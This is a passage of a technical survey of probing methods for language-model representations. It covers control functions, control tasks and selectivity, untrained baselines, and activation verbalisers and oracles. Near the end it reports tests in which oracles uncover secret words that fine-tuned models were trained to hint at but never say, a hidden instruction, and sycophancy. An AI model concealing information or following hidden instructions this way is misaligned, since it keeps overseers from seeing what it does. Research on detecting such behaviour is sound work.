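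### Control functions and gain

Although mutual information cannot separate a representation from its input, it can measure how much the rest of a sentence adds to a single word. For this purpose, Pimentel and colleagues introduced control functions. A control function c takes the representation and discards part of it. Theirs map BERT's vector back to the word it stands for, which is possible in principle if the vectors are unique, and then look up a vector for that word alone. The gain is the information lost along the way:

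G = I(Y;R) − I(Y;c(R)) = H(Y | c(R)) − H(Y | R)

It is equal to a conditional mutual information, the information that R adds for an observer who already has c(R). By definition,

I(Y;R | c(R)) = H(Y | c(R)) − H(Y | R, c(R))

R determines c(R), so c(R) is redundant in the last term, which reduces to H(Y | R). The right-hand side then equals the gain, so the gain is never negative, because conditional mutual information is never negative.

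If the probes are perfect and the representation is injective, R can replace the sentence X, and c(R) can replace the word W, so the gain becomes I(Y;X | W). This is the information that context adds about a word's tag once the word is known. As Pimentel and colleagues put it, a perfect probe gives insights "about language and not about the actual representations", because this quantity is a property of the language, such as English or Turkish, and would be the same for any injective network.

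### The eleven-language experiment

Real probes are imperfect, and Pimentel and colleagues estimated the gain with two of them, one on BERT's vectors and one on a control. Each probe on multilingual BERT or a control was a deep MLP, again the best of 50. One control replaced each word's BERT vector with its fastText vector, and the other with a one-hot code, which only numbers the words. Besides part-of-speech tags, the probes predicted dependency labels, which give a word's grammatical relation to the word it depends on, such as subject or object. For these, the probe received both words' vectors.

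The table shows the estimated gains in bits. A positive number means that the probe on BERT did better.

| Language | Part of speech, over fastText | Part of speech, over one-hot | Dependency label, over fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | −0.06 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Czech | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| English | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Finnish | −0.06 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Indonesian | −0.03 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
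| Korean | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Marathi | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Tamil | −0.11 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| Telugu | −0.00 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| Turkish | −0.13 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| Urdu | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

On part of speech, BERT did better than fastText in only five languages. Pimentel and colleagues inferred that most words are not very ambiguous in their part of speech and that tagging is a poor test of what a contextual representation encodes. On dependency labels, BERT did better in all eleven languages, and its largest advantage was 12% of the label's entropy, in English. That percentage understates the advantage, because the fastText probe left 1.00 bit of uncertainty about the English label and the BERT probe left 0.45, less than half as much.

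The true gain cannot be negative, so the negative estimates must come from error. With D_control and D_BERT for the average divergences of the two probes,

estimated G = G + D_control − D_BERT

A negative estimate therefore means that, sampling noise aside, the BERT probe had the larger error, as in the Turkish case discussed earlier.

Positive estimates are no more reliable, because error in the control probe inflates them. The gain over word identity cannot exceed the uncertainty about the tag that remains once the word is known. Korean has the largest estimated gain in the part-of-speech comparison with fastText, at 0.27 bits, but Pimentel and colleagues use corpus counts to estimate the remaining uncertainty at 0.14 bits. Such counts underestimate the uncertainty when many words are rare, but at least some of the Korean gain is probably due to error in the fastText control probe.

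Assuming that fastText gives each word its own vector, the two controls contain the same information, and a perfect probe would score the same on each. In Tamil, however, the fastText probe reached a cross-entropy of 0.47 bits and the one-hot probe 1.57. A probe trained on one-hot codes has no basis for predictions about words missing from its training data, whereas fastText builds its vectors partly from spelling. The 1.10-bit gap between the controls is four times the largest gain over fastText on part of speech.

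### Two responses to the theorem

Pimentel and colleagues concluded that, if probing means estimating mutual information, looking for syntax in BERT's vectors is pointless, because the answer is known in advance. They acknowledged that earlier researchers might have meant instead that BERT makes syntax easier to extract. They thought the number of layers in a probe was too crude a measure of ease, since one hidden layer is enough if it is wide enough. They suggested that a better representation should make its probe easier to learn, and they called for a rigorous definition but left it to others.

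Hewitt and colleagues accept the theorem, with the caveat that it depends on injectivity, but draw the opposite conclusion, that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing". The reason to study BERT is that its computation makes some properties easier to predict. Mutual information doesn't measure this, because it assumes an observer with unlimited computation, and so it gives BERT and a list of integers the same value. Hewitt and colleagues therefore keep the probe but drop that assumption, and measure how well functions from a fixed family can predict the property.

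## Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang built a control task, which a probe can solve only by memorising words, to measure how well the probe can store a lookup table from words to tags. They then compared the probe's accuracy on this task with its accuracy on the real task.

### How a control task works

A control task uses the same sentences and set of labels as the real task. Researchers draw a random label for each word type (distinct word) and must assign it to every occurrence of that word in both the training and test data. Hewitt and Liang drew from their 45 part-of-speech tags in proportion to how often each occurs, so that common tags stay common. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses the same method for part-of-speech tagging in African languages.

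Take the sentence "We can open the can", with some invented random labels:

| Word | We | can | open | the | can |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tag | pronoun | auxiliary | verb | determiner | noun |
| Control label | adverb | preposition | noun | verb | preposition |

The two occurrences of "can" have different real tags but the same control label. In "Now the can is open", the word "open" is an adjective, but its control label is still "noun". The probe can't work out these labels from grammar or from the labels of other words, because each word's label is drawn independently. It has to recognise each word from its vector and recall its label.

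Researchers train one probe on the real labels and another, from the same family and with the same settings, on the control labels. Then

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Even a probe with a perfect memory cannot know the control labels of words that were missing from its training data. If a share s of the test words appeared in training, and the probe guesses the rest with accuracy c, its expected control accuracy is at most

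s + (1 − s)c

With s at 95% and c at 10%, the ceiling is 95.5%. The real task has no such ceiling because a probe can tag a new word by its context or its resemblance to known words. Unseen words therefore tend to add a little to selectivity.

When the training and test sets share no words, the control score falls to chance. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes language models on character counting, gives this as a reason not to use control tasks. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) did use a control task in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, where some linear probes predicted how common a word or short sequence is and no test item appeared in the training set. The control probes had a negative R², so subtracting it made selectivity higher than the score on the real task.

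Hewitt and Liang also built a control task for dependency edges. Here the probe has to find each word's parent, the word on which it depends grammatically. The labels are positions in the sentence, and their number varies with its length, so a fixed random position would not always exist. Hewitt and Liang instead gave each word type one of three rules, with equal probability:

- attach the word to itself;
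- attach it to the first word of the sentence;
- attach it to the last word.

If "can" gets the first-word rule, both of its occurrences in the example attach to "We". The resulting links don't have to form a tree, because the score counts each word separately.

### Results on ELMo's first layer

Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on 39,832 sentences of the Penn Treebank, a corpus of parsed English. For dependency edges, they replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one, which scores a possible parent by multiplying its vector, a learned matrix and the dependent word's vector. The table gives accuracies in percent and selectivity in percentage points. The MLPs have 1,000 units in each hidden layer by default, and the last column uses settings that Hewitt and Liang picked by hand to raise selectivity while keeping accuracy high.

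| Task and probe | Accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity | Selectivity with 40% dropout | Selectivity after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 29.8 | 33.0 |
| Part of speech, MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 16.6 |
| Part of speech, MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 15.4 |
| Dependency edges, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 | 16.7 | 7.9 |
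| Dependency edges, MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 6.2 |
| Dependency edges, MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 3.0 |

An MLP probe with a hidden layer scored 0.1 points higher than a linear probe on part-of-speech tagging and 21.6 points higher on the control task. Hewitt and Liang therefore suggest that the MLP's small advantage in tagging may come from its greater expressivity. The linear probe also memorised a good deal, since its control accuracy of 71.2% is far above chance.

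The text of the 2019 paper reports a selectivity of 16.7 for the default bilinear probe, but that is the figure for the version with dropout. The default probe's selectivity is 6.6, so it differs less from the MLPs on dependency edges than the text suggests. Control accuracies are all high on this task, perhaps because one of three rules is easier to memorise than one of 45 tags.

The MLPs were also clearly more accurate on dependency edges. Hewitt and Liang conclude that a bilinear probe misses some of the syntactic information in ELMo, and that an MLP can be worth using despite its lower selectivity. The evidence is weaker after tuning. The MLP with two hidden layers was still 1.8 points more accurate than the bilinear probe, but the MLP with one hidden layer was slightly less accurate than the bilinear probe.

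The linear probe and the MLP made different mistakes in tagging. The MLP was better at telling adjectives from nouns, as in "rental equipment", but it often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, where the corpus labels it singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP combined separate signs of plurality and of being a name, in which case the probe partly created the distinction itself.

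### Constraints that raise selectivity

Hewitt and Liang tried six ways of limiting a probe, and shrinking the hidden layer was among the most effective. With 10 hidden units instead of 1,000, the selectivity of the one-hidden-layer tagging probe rose from 4.5 to 16.6, and its accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. Ten numbers are presumably enough to separate 45 tags but too few to distinguish thousands of words. Restricting the linear probe's matrix to rank 10, which also reduces its input to 10 numbers, raised selectivity to 33.0.

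Training on 10% or 1% of the sentences also made the tagging probes more selective. Hewitt and Liang reasoned that a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of words. But a smaller training set also contains fewer word types, which lowers the maximum control accuracy and so raises selectivity by itself. On dependency edges, training on fewer sentences reduced the probes' accuracy on the real task too much to be useful.

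Weight decay, which penalises large weights, worked best on dependency edges. It raised the selectivity of the one-hidden-layer MLP from −0.7 to 6.2 but lowered its accuracy by 1.8 points.

Dropout was the most popular way to regularize probes at the time, but its effect on selectivity was inconsistent. It slightly reduced the selectivity of both tagging MLPs but more than doubled that of the bilinear probe, where it did better than the weight decay that Hewitt and Liang chose. Early stopping had little effect on tagging. Even the methods that worked did so only at some settings, so a researcher who wants a selective MLP has to search for the right ones.

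### Untrained networks as a baseline

A control task changes the probe's labels, while an older check keeps them and replaces the network with an untrained one. Zhang and Bowman (2018) used this check in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*. They probed LSTMs, networks that read a sentence word by word, after training on tasks such as translation and language modelling, and compared them with an LSTM that still had its random initial weights. Their probe was an MLP with 1,000 hidden units, trained on 100%, 10% and 1% of the labelled data.

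The table shows part-of-speech accuracy in percent. The lookup baseline gives every word the tag it had most often in the training data.

| Probe training data | Untrained LSTM, first layer | Best trained LSTM | Lookup baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93.7 | 97.0 | 89.9 |
| 10% | 90.5 | 96.1 | 88.6 |
| 1% | 74.5 | 94.8 | 81.8 |

With all the data, the untrained network came within 3.3 points of the best trained one. With 1% of the data, it was 20.3 points behind and did worse than the lookup table. On a harder task, with 1,327 labels that describe how each word combines with its neighbours, the gap also widened, from about 8 points to more than 20.

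Zhang and Bowman argue that the probe can work out the neighbouring words from an untrained network's vector and memorise combinations of words with their tags, which takes many examples. To test this, they trained probes to identify nearby words, and the probes did better on untrained networks than on any of the trained ones. They concluded that the trained networks' advantage in tagging came from syntactic features and could not be due to word identity alone.

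The result shows that the measurement depends on the size of the probe's training set. A researcher who used only the full data might conclude that the LSTM had learned little about parts of speech from its training, while one who used 1% of the data would conclude that it had learned a lot.

### Comparing layers

Earlier studies had found that ELMo's first layer gave higher part-of-speech accuracy than its second. Hewitt and Liang asked whether the first layer really represents parts of speech better. They probed both layers and, as a baseline, an untrained LSTM that took ELMo's trained word embeddings as input, so only the part of the network that combines words in context was random. The table gives the results for linear probes.

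| Representation | Accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM on ELMo's word embeddings | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

With the linear probe, the second layer's accuracy is 0.6 points lower than the first layer's and barely higher than the untrained network's. With an MLP, it is slightly lower than the untrained network's, at 97.0% against 97.1%. Yet the second layer's selectivity with the linear probe is 5.4 points higher than the first layer's, entirely because accuracy on the control task drops by 6.0 points.

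Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may come from word identity, which is a useful clue to part of speech. Words are easier to recognise from the first layer because it is closer to the input. A probe on the second layer has less access to this clue and must rely more on other features. Hewitt and Liang present this as an alternative hypothesis and leave open which layer represents parts of speech better.

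They also say every probe is more selective on the second layer for both tasks, but in their table the bilinear probe's selectivity on dependency edges is 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second.

More recent models show a similar change with depth. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 language models for inflection, the grammatical form of a word, such as plural or past tense. At the bottom of Llama-3-8B, a linear probe had an accuracy of 91.2% but a selectivity of only 4.1 points. A quarter of the way up, accuracy was 97.1% and selectivity was 51.6 points, so control accuracy had fallen from 87.1% to 45.5%.

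Linear probes were usually more selective than MLPs in these models too. Halfway through the layers of Llama-3-8B, the linear probe and the MLP had almost the same accuracy on inflection (97.4% and 97.7%), but their selectivities were 48.2 and 41.4 points. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, the MLP was more selective.

### Interpreting selectivity

If a probe has both high accuracy and high selectivity, it could not have reached its score by memorising an arbitrary label for each word, so the vectors must make the real labels easier to learn than arbitrary ones. This conclusion applies only to the representation, probe family and amount of training data tested.

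A representation may have high selectivity without encoding context. If word embeddings place nouns near other nouns, a linear probe can easily separate them from verbs, while random labels remain hard to learn. This probably explains why the untrained LSTM in the ELMo experiment had a selectivity of 20.6, even though it had learned nothing about how words combine. Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property. Hewitt and Liang made a weaker claim when they proposed selectivity as a guide to a probe's expressivity and as context for its accuracy.

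Low selectivity does not show that a property is absent from a representation. The linear probe and the MLP had selectivities of 26.0 and 4.5 on the same ELMo vectors, so the difference came from the probes. A low value means that the probe could have memorised much of the task, but it does not show whether the probe did so. Critics also dispute whether memorising would matter.

Selectivity can be negative for a property that a model gradually learns to represent. Wang and colleagues probed 19 training checkpoints of each of two Pythia language models for a word's distance from its grammatical parent and its depth in the parse. Selectivity was below zero at every checkpoint, because these properties depend on context and are harder to read from the vector than the word's identity. It still rose steadily during training, and nearly all of the rise came from the real task, since the control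 scores hardly changed. For these properties, the change in selectivity during training is more informative than its value at any one checkpoint.

Selectivity is also hard to compare across properties. Li and Subramani trained probes to predict a word's lexeme, its base form, such as "walk" for "walked". At the bottom of Llama-3-8B, accuracy was 86.4% and selectivity was about zero. They attribute low selectivity of this kind to surface correlations. But a word form nearly always has the same lexeme, so a probe can mostly solve the real task by memorizing a lexeme for each word form. A control task built from word types would therefore be about as easy as the real one, whatever the network had learned.

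The labels in a word-type control depend only on the current word. The control can therefore detect a probe that memorises individual words, but not one that memorises combinations of neighbouring words, as Zhang and Bowman suspected probes of doing. For this reason, Hewitt and Liang recommended using control tasks alongside untrained networks.

For data other than words, the random labels need a structure that matches the suspected shortcut. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) uses plain random labels instead of fixed labels for word types. Control accuracy stayed near chance in all four models, so subtracting it made almost no difference. On average, the changes in selectivity matched the changes in raw accuracy to within 0.05 points.

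*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the control more closely to its data. Its probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Transplants of early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, as Hewitt and Liang did for words. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any link between a state and its label. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average AUC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must have used more than position.

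## Objections to selectivity, and the replies

In the paper that recommended bigger probes, Pimentel and colleagues also criticised control tasks. They agreed with Hewitt and Liang that a probe's score needs a baseline, but thought random labels for word types were the wrong one. They also thought low selectivity was a poor reason to choose a weaker probe.

### Is the control task too easy?

A control task gives a word the same label in every sentence, even when its real tag depends on context. Pimentel and colleagues consider this a defect, because selectivity subtracts the score on a trivial task from the score on a task that looks like language.

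The mismatch is one reason selectivity can be negative for properties that depend on context, so zero is not a meaningful threshold.

The lack of ambiguity is deliberate, though, because a control that also required context would no longer isolate a probe's ability to memorise words. Researchers can test whether a probe memorises pairs of neighbouring words by giving each pair a random label, so that the same word can have different labels in different contexts. Wang and colleagues did this in 2026 for pairs and triples of tokens. The objection therefore applies to only one kind of control task.

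Pimentel and colleagues also point out that a control task can be solved without training. One can store the training words with their labels, look up each test word, and guess the most common label for words not on the list. This "probe" has no learned parameters, and no other method can beat it on average.

However, the list stores information even if it has no parameters. With 45 tags, each entry takes up to 5.5 bits, so a list of 10,000 words stores up to 55,000 bits, all copied from the training labels. The control score measures how much of such a list a probe can reproduce when it receives vectors instead of words. The linear probe and the MLPs on ELMo had very different control scores, so the task separates probes well even though its best solution is trivial. The example is a stronger objection to measuring expressivity by counting parameters than to selectivity.

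### Is memorising a fault?

Choosing the most selective probe means choosing one that is bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues question why this is desirable, since people memorise much of their language, including its words.

The best reply is that selectivity penalises memorisation by the probe, not by the network that probing is meant to study. A network that has learned from its training text that "dog" is usually a noun can place the vector for "dog" near those of other nouns, so that a selective probe can easily identify it as a noun. A probe that stores the tag for "dog" in its own weights has learned it from the researcher's labelled examples.

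The reply has a drawback, because a network might also store some facts item by item, with no pattern shared across the vectors. Suppose a network encoded gender differently for each French noun. A probe could then learn the genders only one noun at a time, as it would learn random labels, so selectivity would be low even though the network contained the information. Selectivity therefore favours properties that the network encodes in a regular way.

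### Do bad mistakes call for stronger probes?

Hewitt and Liang gave two examples in which their unselective MLP seemed misleading. It made mistakes on words such as "Systems", and it was no more accurate on ELMo's second layer than on an untrained network. Pimentel and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from both examples, which is that researchers should replace a probe that makes mistakes with a better one. They argue that selective probes must misrepresent the network more often, since complex probes are more accurate overall.

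The MLP's lead in accuracy on tagging was too small to support this argument. The argument is more convincing for dependency edges, but Hewitt and Liang themselves accepted the less selective probe for that task.

The two sides also define mistakes differently. Pimentel and colleagues count wrong tags. Hewitt and Liang wanted to know whether the network itself makes the distinction that the probe makes. Accuracy cannot show this, because a probe can get a tag right by combining features that the network keeps apart.

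A stronger probe would not help in comparing the layers. If the input can be recovered from both the untrained network and ELMo's second layer, then by Pimentel and colleagues' own theorem a perfect probe would score the same on both, and only an imperfect probe could find a difference. Pimentel and colleagues come close to granting this when they write that the linear probe's result shows the information is perhaps "more accessible" in ELMo. Hewitt and Liang cared about accessibility, so the disagreement on this point is mainly about what probing is for.

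### Are selectivity and gain equivalent?

Zhu and Rudzicz tried to reconcile Hewitt and Liang's control task with Pimentel and colleagues' control function. The control task changes the labels, while the control function changes the representation. The gain is the information that the control function removes. Zhu and Rudzicz argued that the two methods have the same error, apart from irrelevant terms.

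To compare them, they measured selectivity in cross-entropy instead of accuracy. Write C for the control label, and D_Y and D_C for the probes' average divergences from the true probabilities on the real and control tasks. The cross-entropies are

H_q(Y | R) = H(Y) − I(Y;R) + D_Y

H_q(C | R) = H(C) − I(C;R) + D_C

A lower cross-entropy is better, so selectivity in bits is the second line minus the first:

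I(Y;R) − I(C;R) + H(C) − H(Y) + D_C − D_Y

H(Y) and H(C) don't depend on the probe or the representation. Zhu and Rudzicz treat I(C;R) as a constant too, on the ground that random labels are independent of the representation. What remains is

selectivity in bits = I(Y;R) + D_C − D_Y + a constant

The estimated gain has the same form, since it equals the true gain plus the control probe's divergence minus the main probe's. In both cases, the error is a difference between two divergences that nobody can calculate. In an appendix, Zhu and Rudzicz add that if both controls are perfectly random and all probes have the same settings, the two errors differ only by terms that depend on how common each label is.

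The independence assumption is false for the control tasks used in practice. Once drawn, a control label depends only on the word, and the word can be recovered from the vector, so I(C;R) equals H(C), its maximum, rather than zero. If the labels were independent of the vectors, no probe could do better on average than guessing the most common label, yet the linear probe on ELMo scored 71.2% on the control task. The matching assumption about gain also fails. It requires the control function to remove all information about the tag, but in the 2020 experiments a probe on English fastText vectors left only 0.39 of the tag's 3.61 bits unexplained.

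With I(C;R) equal to H(C), the formula becomes

selectivity in bits = D_C − D_Y − H(Y | R)

The algebra still holds, because I(C;R) is the same for every representation that identifies the word. But the corrected formula changes the meaning of D_C. Zhu and Rudzicz treat D_C as part of the error and would like it to be close to D_Y. In the corrected formula, it is the probe's whole cross-entropy on the control task, and Hewitt and Liang want it to be large, because a large value means that the probe cannot memorise.

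The table shows the effect for three invented probes, each with the same settings on every task. The representation leaves 0.2 bits of uncertainty about the tag and the word alone leaves 0.5, so the true gain is 0.3 bits.

| Probe | Divergence, real task and control function | Divergence, control task | Selectivity (bits) | Estimated gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.10 | 2.00 | 1.70 | 0.30 |
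| Large | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | −0.20 | 0.30 |

All three probes estimate the gain correctly, but selectivity falls as the probe improves and is never above zero for a perfect probe. A researcher choosing by selectivity would pick the small probe, but one who wanted the tightest bound on mutual information would pick the perfect one.

Zhu and Rudzicz also tested the agreement empirically. They trained part-of-speech probes on multilingual BERT with more than 10,000 combinations of settings, such as size, learning rate and weight decay, and ranked the combinations by each criterion. The table gives the Spearman correlations between rankings, which are 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The last two columns compare the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion.

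| Language | Selectivity and gain | Two versions of selectivity | Two versions of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| French | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Spanish | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

They conclude that selectivity and gain "highly agree", because the correlations in the first column are about as high as those in the other two. But all nine correlations are below 0.2, so none of the rankings predicts another well. If anything, the experiment suggests that switching from accuracy to cross-entropy reorders the probes about as much as switching controls does.

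The practical advice was more consistent. By both criteria, stopping training before 24,000 steps could make probes worse, a small weight decay helped, and one hidden layer of 40 to 80 units did better than the simplest probes.

The decomposition undermines the idea that gain is theoretically sound and selectivity is not, because both depend on errors that nobody can observe. It leaves open whether a probe should be able to memorise, which is most of what the two papers disagreed about.

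### Using the network as its own probe

Linear probes and MLPs start from random weights, so they contain no information about the task before training. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tried a probe that contains a good deal of information from the start. They gave the language model GPT-2 a sentence followed by a repetition of the word in question, and had it predict the next token from a set of new symbols, one for each tag. GPT-2's weights stayed frozen, and training adjusted only a prefix, the equivalent of 200 artificial tokens placed before the sentence to steer the model towards the task.

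They compared this method with an MLP probe and a logistic regression probe on GPT-2's vectors, then repeated the comparison on a GPT-2 with random weights. The table gives accuracies in percent and selectivity in percentage points.

| Method | Real task | Control task | Selectivity | Real task, random GPT-2 | Control task, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
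| MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Logistic regression | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

On the random network, prompting barely beat the 12.58% accuracy of always guessing the most common tag. By that test, prompting learns almost nothing on its own and is the best of the three methods, even though it has the lowest selectivity.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan fault the control task, arguing that if random labels measured only the probe's learning, the control score should be the same for any representation. However, the control score for prompting fell from 74.48% to 7.66% when GPT-2's weights were random. They are right that the control score also depends on the representation, and Hewitt and Liang had already relied on this when they compared ELMo's layers. Selectivity describes a probe and a representation together, so it is misleading only when used to measure the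 probe alone.

The test on a random network is also flawed, because a prefix works through GPT-2's layers, and random weights do no useful computation for it to steer. Failure there therefore doesn't show that a prompted model cannot memorise, and with the trained network the prompted model did memorise, reaching 74.48%.

The comparison on the real task is also slightly uneven. The other two probes read a word's GPT-2 vector, which depends only on the text up to that word. The prompt repeats the word after the sentence, so the model can use the context on both sides of the word's original position. This may explain part of prompting's lead, which was small for tagging but more than five points for classifying names.

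### Why random labels miss prior knowledge

A control task measures how well a probe can learn arbitrary labels from examples, not any knowledge built into the probe beforehand. Suppose a probe recovers the sentence from the vectors, runs an already trained English tagger on it, and can learn very little else. It would score about 97% on the real task. On the control task it would score close to chance, because the tagger doesn't help with arbitrary labels. Its selectivity would be near the maximum, even though the tagger, rather than the vectors, supplied the linguistic knowledge.

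Subtracting the control score makes sense only if the probe starts with no more information about the real task than about the control task. This is a reasonable assumption for a linear probe with random initial weights, but not for a pretrained language model used as a probe, because pretraining already makes it more likely to label "dog" as a noun. The subtraction removes what the probe could have memorised from its training labels, but not the information it already had about the real labels.

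Detecting a probe's prior knowledge requires a different control. Researchers can keep that knowledge but withhold the representation, for example by giving the probe only the input text. They can also test for information that the network has but the probe lacks.

### Language models that describe activations

Prior knowledge became a practical problem when researchers began using language models to describe activations in words. A verbaliser is a language model that receives activations from another model, the target, and answers questions about them. It can answer questions that nobody anticipated when training it, but its weights already encode most of the facts people are likely to ask about.

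*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether verbalisers reveal anything beyond the target model's input text. It studied two methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into the prompt of an unmodified model, while Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbaliser on questions and answers about activations. The test questions came from an existing benchmark and asked for facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport.

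In the simplest control, the same language model received the input text and the question but no activations. Llama-3.1-8B answered 64% of the questions correctly this way, the same as LIT, while Patchscopes answered 38% correctly. For Ministral-8B, the figures were 68% for the text alone, 61% for LIT and 27% for Patchscopes. A high score on this benchmark is therefore not evidence that a verbaliser has learned anything about its target.

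They then checked whether a verbaliser could work by text inversion, which means reconstructing the input and answering from the reconstruction. They trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from the activations at layer 15, and gave an ordinary Llama only the reconstruction. The average score was again 64%. Inversion would therefore be enough to explain LIT's results, but the test doesn't show that LIT works that way.

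A third experiment used facts that no verbaliser could know in advance. Li and colleagues invented people with a home country, a favourite food and other attributes, and fine-tuned the target on their biographies. They made three versions:

- In PersonaQA, the attributes fit the stereotypes that go with each name.
- In PersonaQA-Shuffled, they reassigned the attributes at random.
- In PersonaQA-Fantasy, the people and the attributes were both made up.

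LIT named the right country 72% of the time in the stereotyped version, 3% in the shuffled version and never in the fantasy version. A model that had not been trained on facts about these people and received only the text got 36% in the stereotyped version. When the verbaliser read activations from the target trained on shuffled facts, its answers matched the original stereotypes more often than the facts the target had learned, so the stereotypes must have come from the verbaliser.

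Li and colleagues also reversed the arrangement by training the verbaliser, and not the target, on the fantasy biographies. A faithful method should then have recovered none of the attributes, but LIT scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the attribute. Some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since the verbaliser's training data had at most ten values for each attribute, but none can have come from the target.

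The zero scores in the fantasy version are harder to interpret, because a correct answer required the verbaliser to produce invented words it had never seen. The target's activations may also have contained little of the relevant information. In a follow-up with more people and fewer values, a logistic probe trained directly on those activations scored only 18% to 38%.

### Activation oracles and later replies

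Karvonen, Chua and colleagues replied in *Activation Oracles* (2025) with broader training and with tests in which the text does not contain the answer. An activation oracle is a verbaliser fine-tuned on a varied mixture of tasks. They fine-tuned theirs on about a million examples, including questions about system prompts, yes-or-no classification, and predicting the text before or after a stretch of activations.

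One test used 20 copies of a Gemma model, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle had never been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model, so it could not have known the words beforehand. It named the right word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that inspects a model's internals. In another test the target followed a hidden instruction, and the oracle identified it 59% of the time, against 52%. This is weaker evidence, because the prompt contained the instruction in encoded form, and a verbaliser could recover that text and decode it.

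Karvonen and colleagues also rebuilt the shuffled PersonaQA test and gave the target only a person's name. Accuracy on the open models rose from about 5% for an untrained oracle to about 14% for the full version, and it reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. Oracles can therefore read a little knowledge that is in neither the text nor their own weights. The researchers also report that oracles often guess wrong without showing uncertainty.

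*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) tried to make the tests themselves resistant to text inversion. A language model cut a target's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. Training on such questions raised the oracle's score on the paper's benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance, and further changes raised it to 0.435.

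They also compared an oracle with a model that saw the full text, asking each why a model was about to backtrack in its reasoning. With activations from the last 50 tokens, the oracle scored 2.10 out of 5 and beat the model that saw the text. With only the final token's activation, it scored 1.26. On a set of narrower tasks, though, specially trained oracles never beat simple linear probes, so a more expressive probe with more information did not extract more there.

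An oracle's prior tendencies can also lower its score. The original oracle's accuracy at detecting sycophancy was 50%, the chance level, because it tended to answer "No" to everything. When Bauer and colleagues instead compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No", its AUC was 0.83.

The cleanest reply is to hold the text fixed and change the network. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies one verbaliser to three fine-tuned copies of a model, each with its own secret word. At the positions where the text was identical for all three copies, the verbaliser named the copy's own word 12% to 25% of the time. Because the text and the verbaliser were the same, neither text inversion nor prior knowledge can explain why the answer changes from copy to copy. The rates are low, but they are enough to show that some of the answer comes from the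 activations.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) separates reading an activation from answering questions about it. One model describes the activation in text without seeing the question, and another answers from that text without seeing the activation. The first model therefore can't tailor its description to the question, and a researcher can inspect what it wrote. The second model's knowledge of the world still influences its answers, but the design makes that influence easier to locate.

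### Controls for ordinary probes in 2026

Recent controls for conventional probes usually test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state will succeed, and the suspected shortcut is the state's position. One control gave every position its own random label. Its probes reached an average AUC of 0.615 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.599 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they could partly tell where a state came from. A second control shuffled the real labels among the states at each position. Its averages were only 0.552 and 0.532, so knowing the position helps little in predicting success.

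The researchers also kept all states from one question on the same side of the split between training and test data, so a probe could not score well by memorising a chain. But shuffling labels among the states at a position also breaks the link between a label and its question, so a probe that only detected signs of an easy question would beat this control without distinguishing good states from bad ones within a chain. Shuffling labels within each question would test for this shortcut.

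Wang and colleagues ruled out memorised token sequences by splitting the data so that no test sequence appeared in training. However, they tested a pair of tokens only if both tokens appeared in training, which left 451 of 1,035 pairs. A probe can therefore still learn something about each token and combine what it learned.

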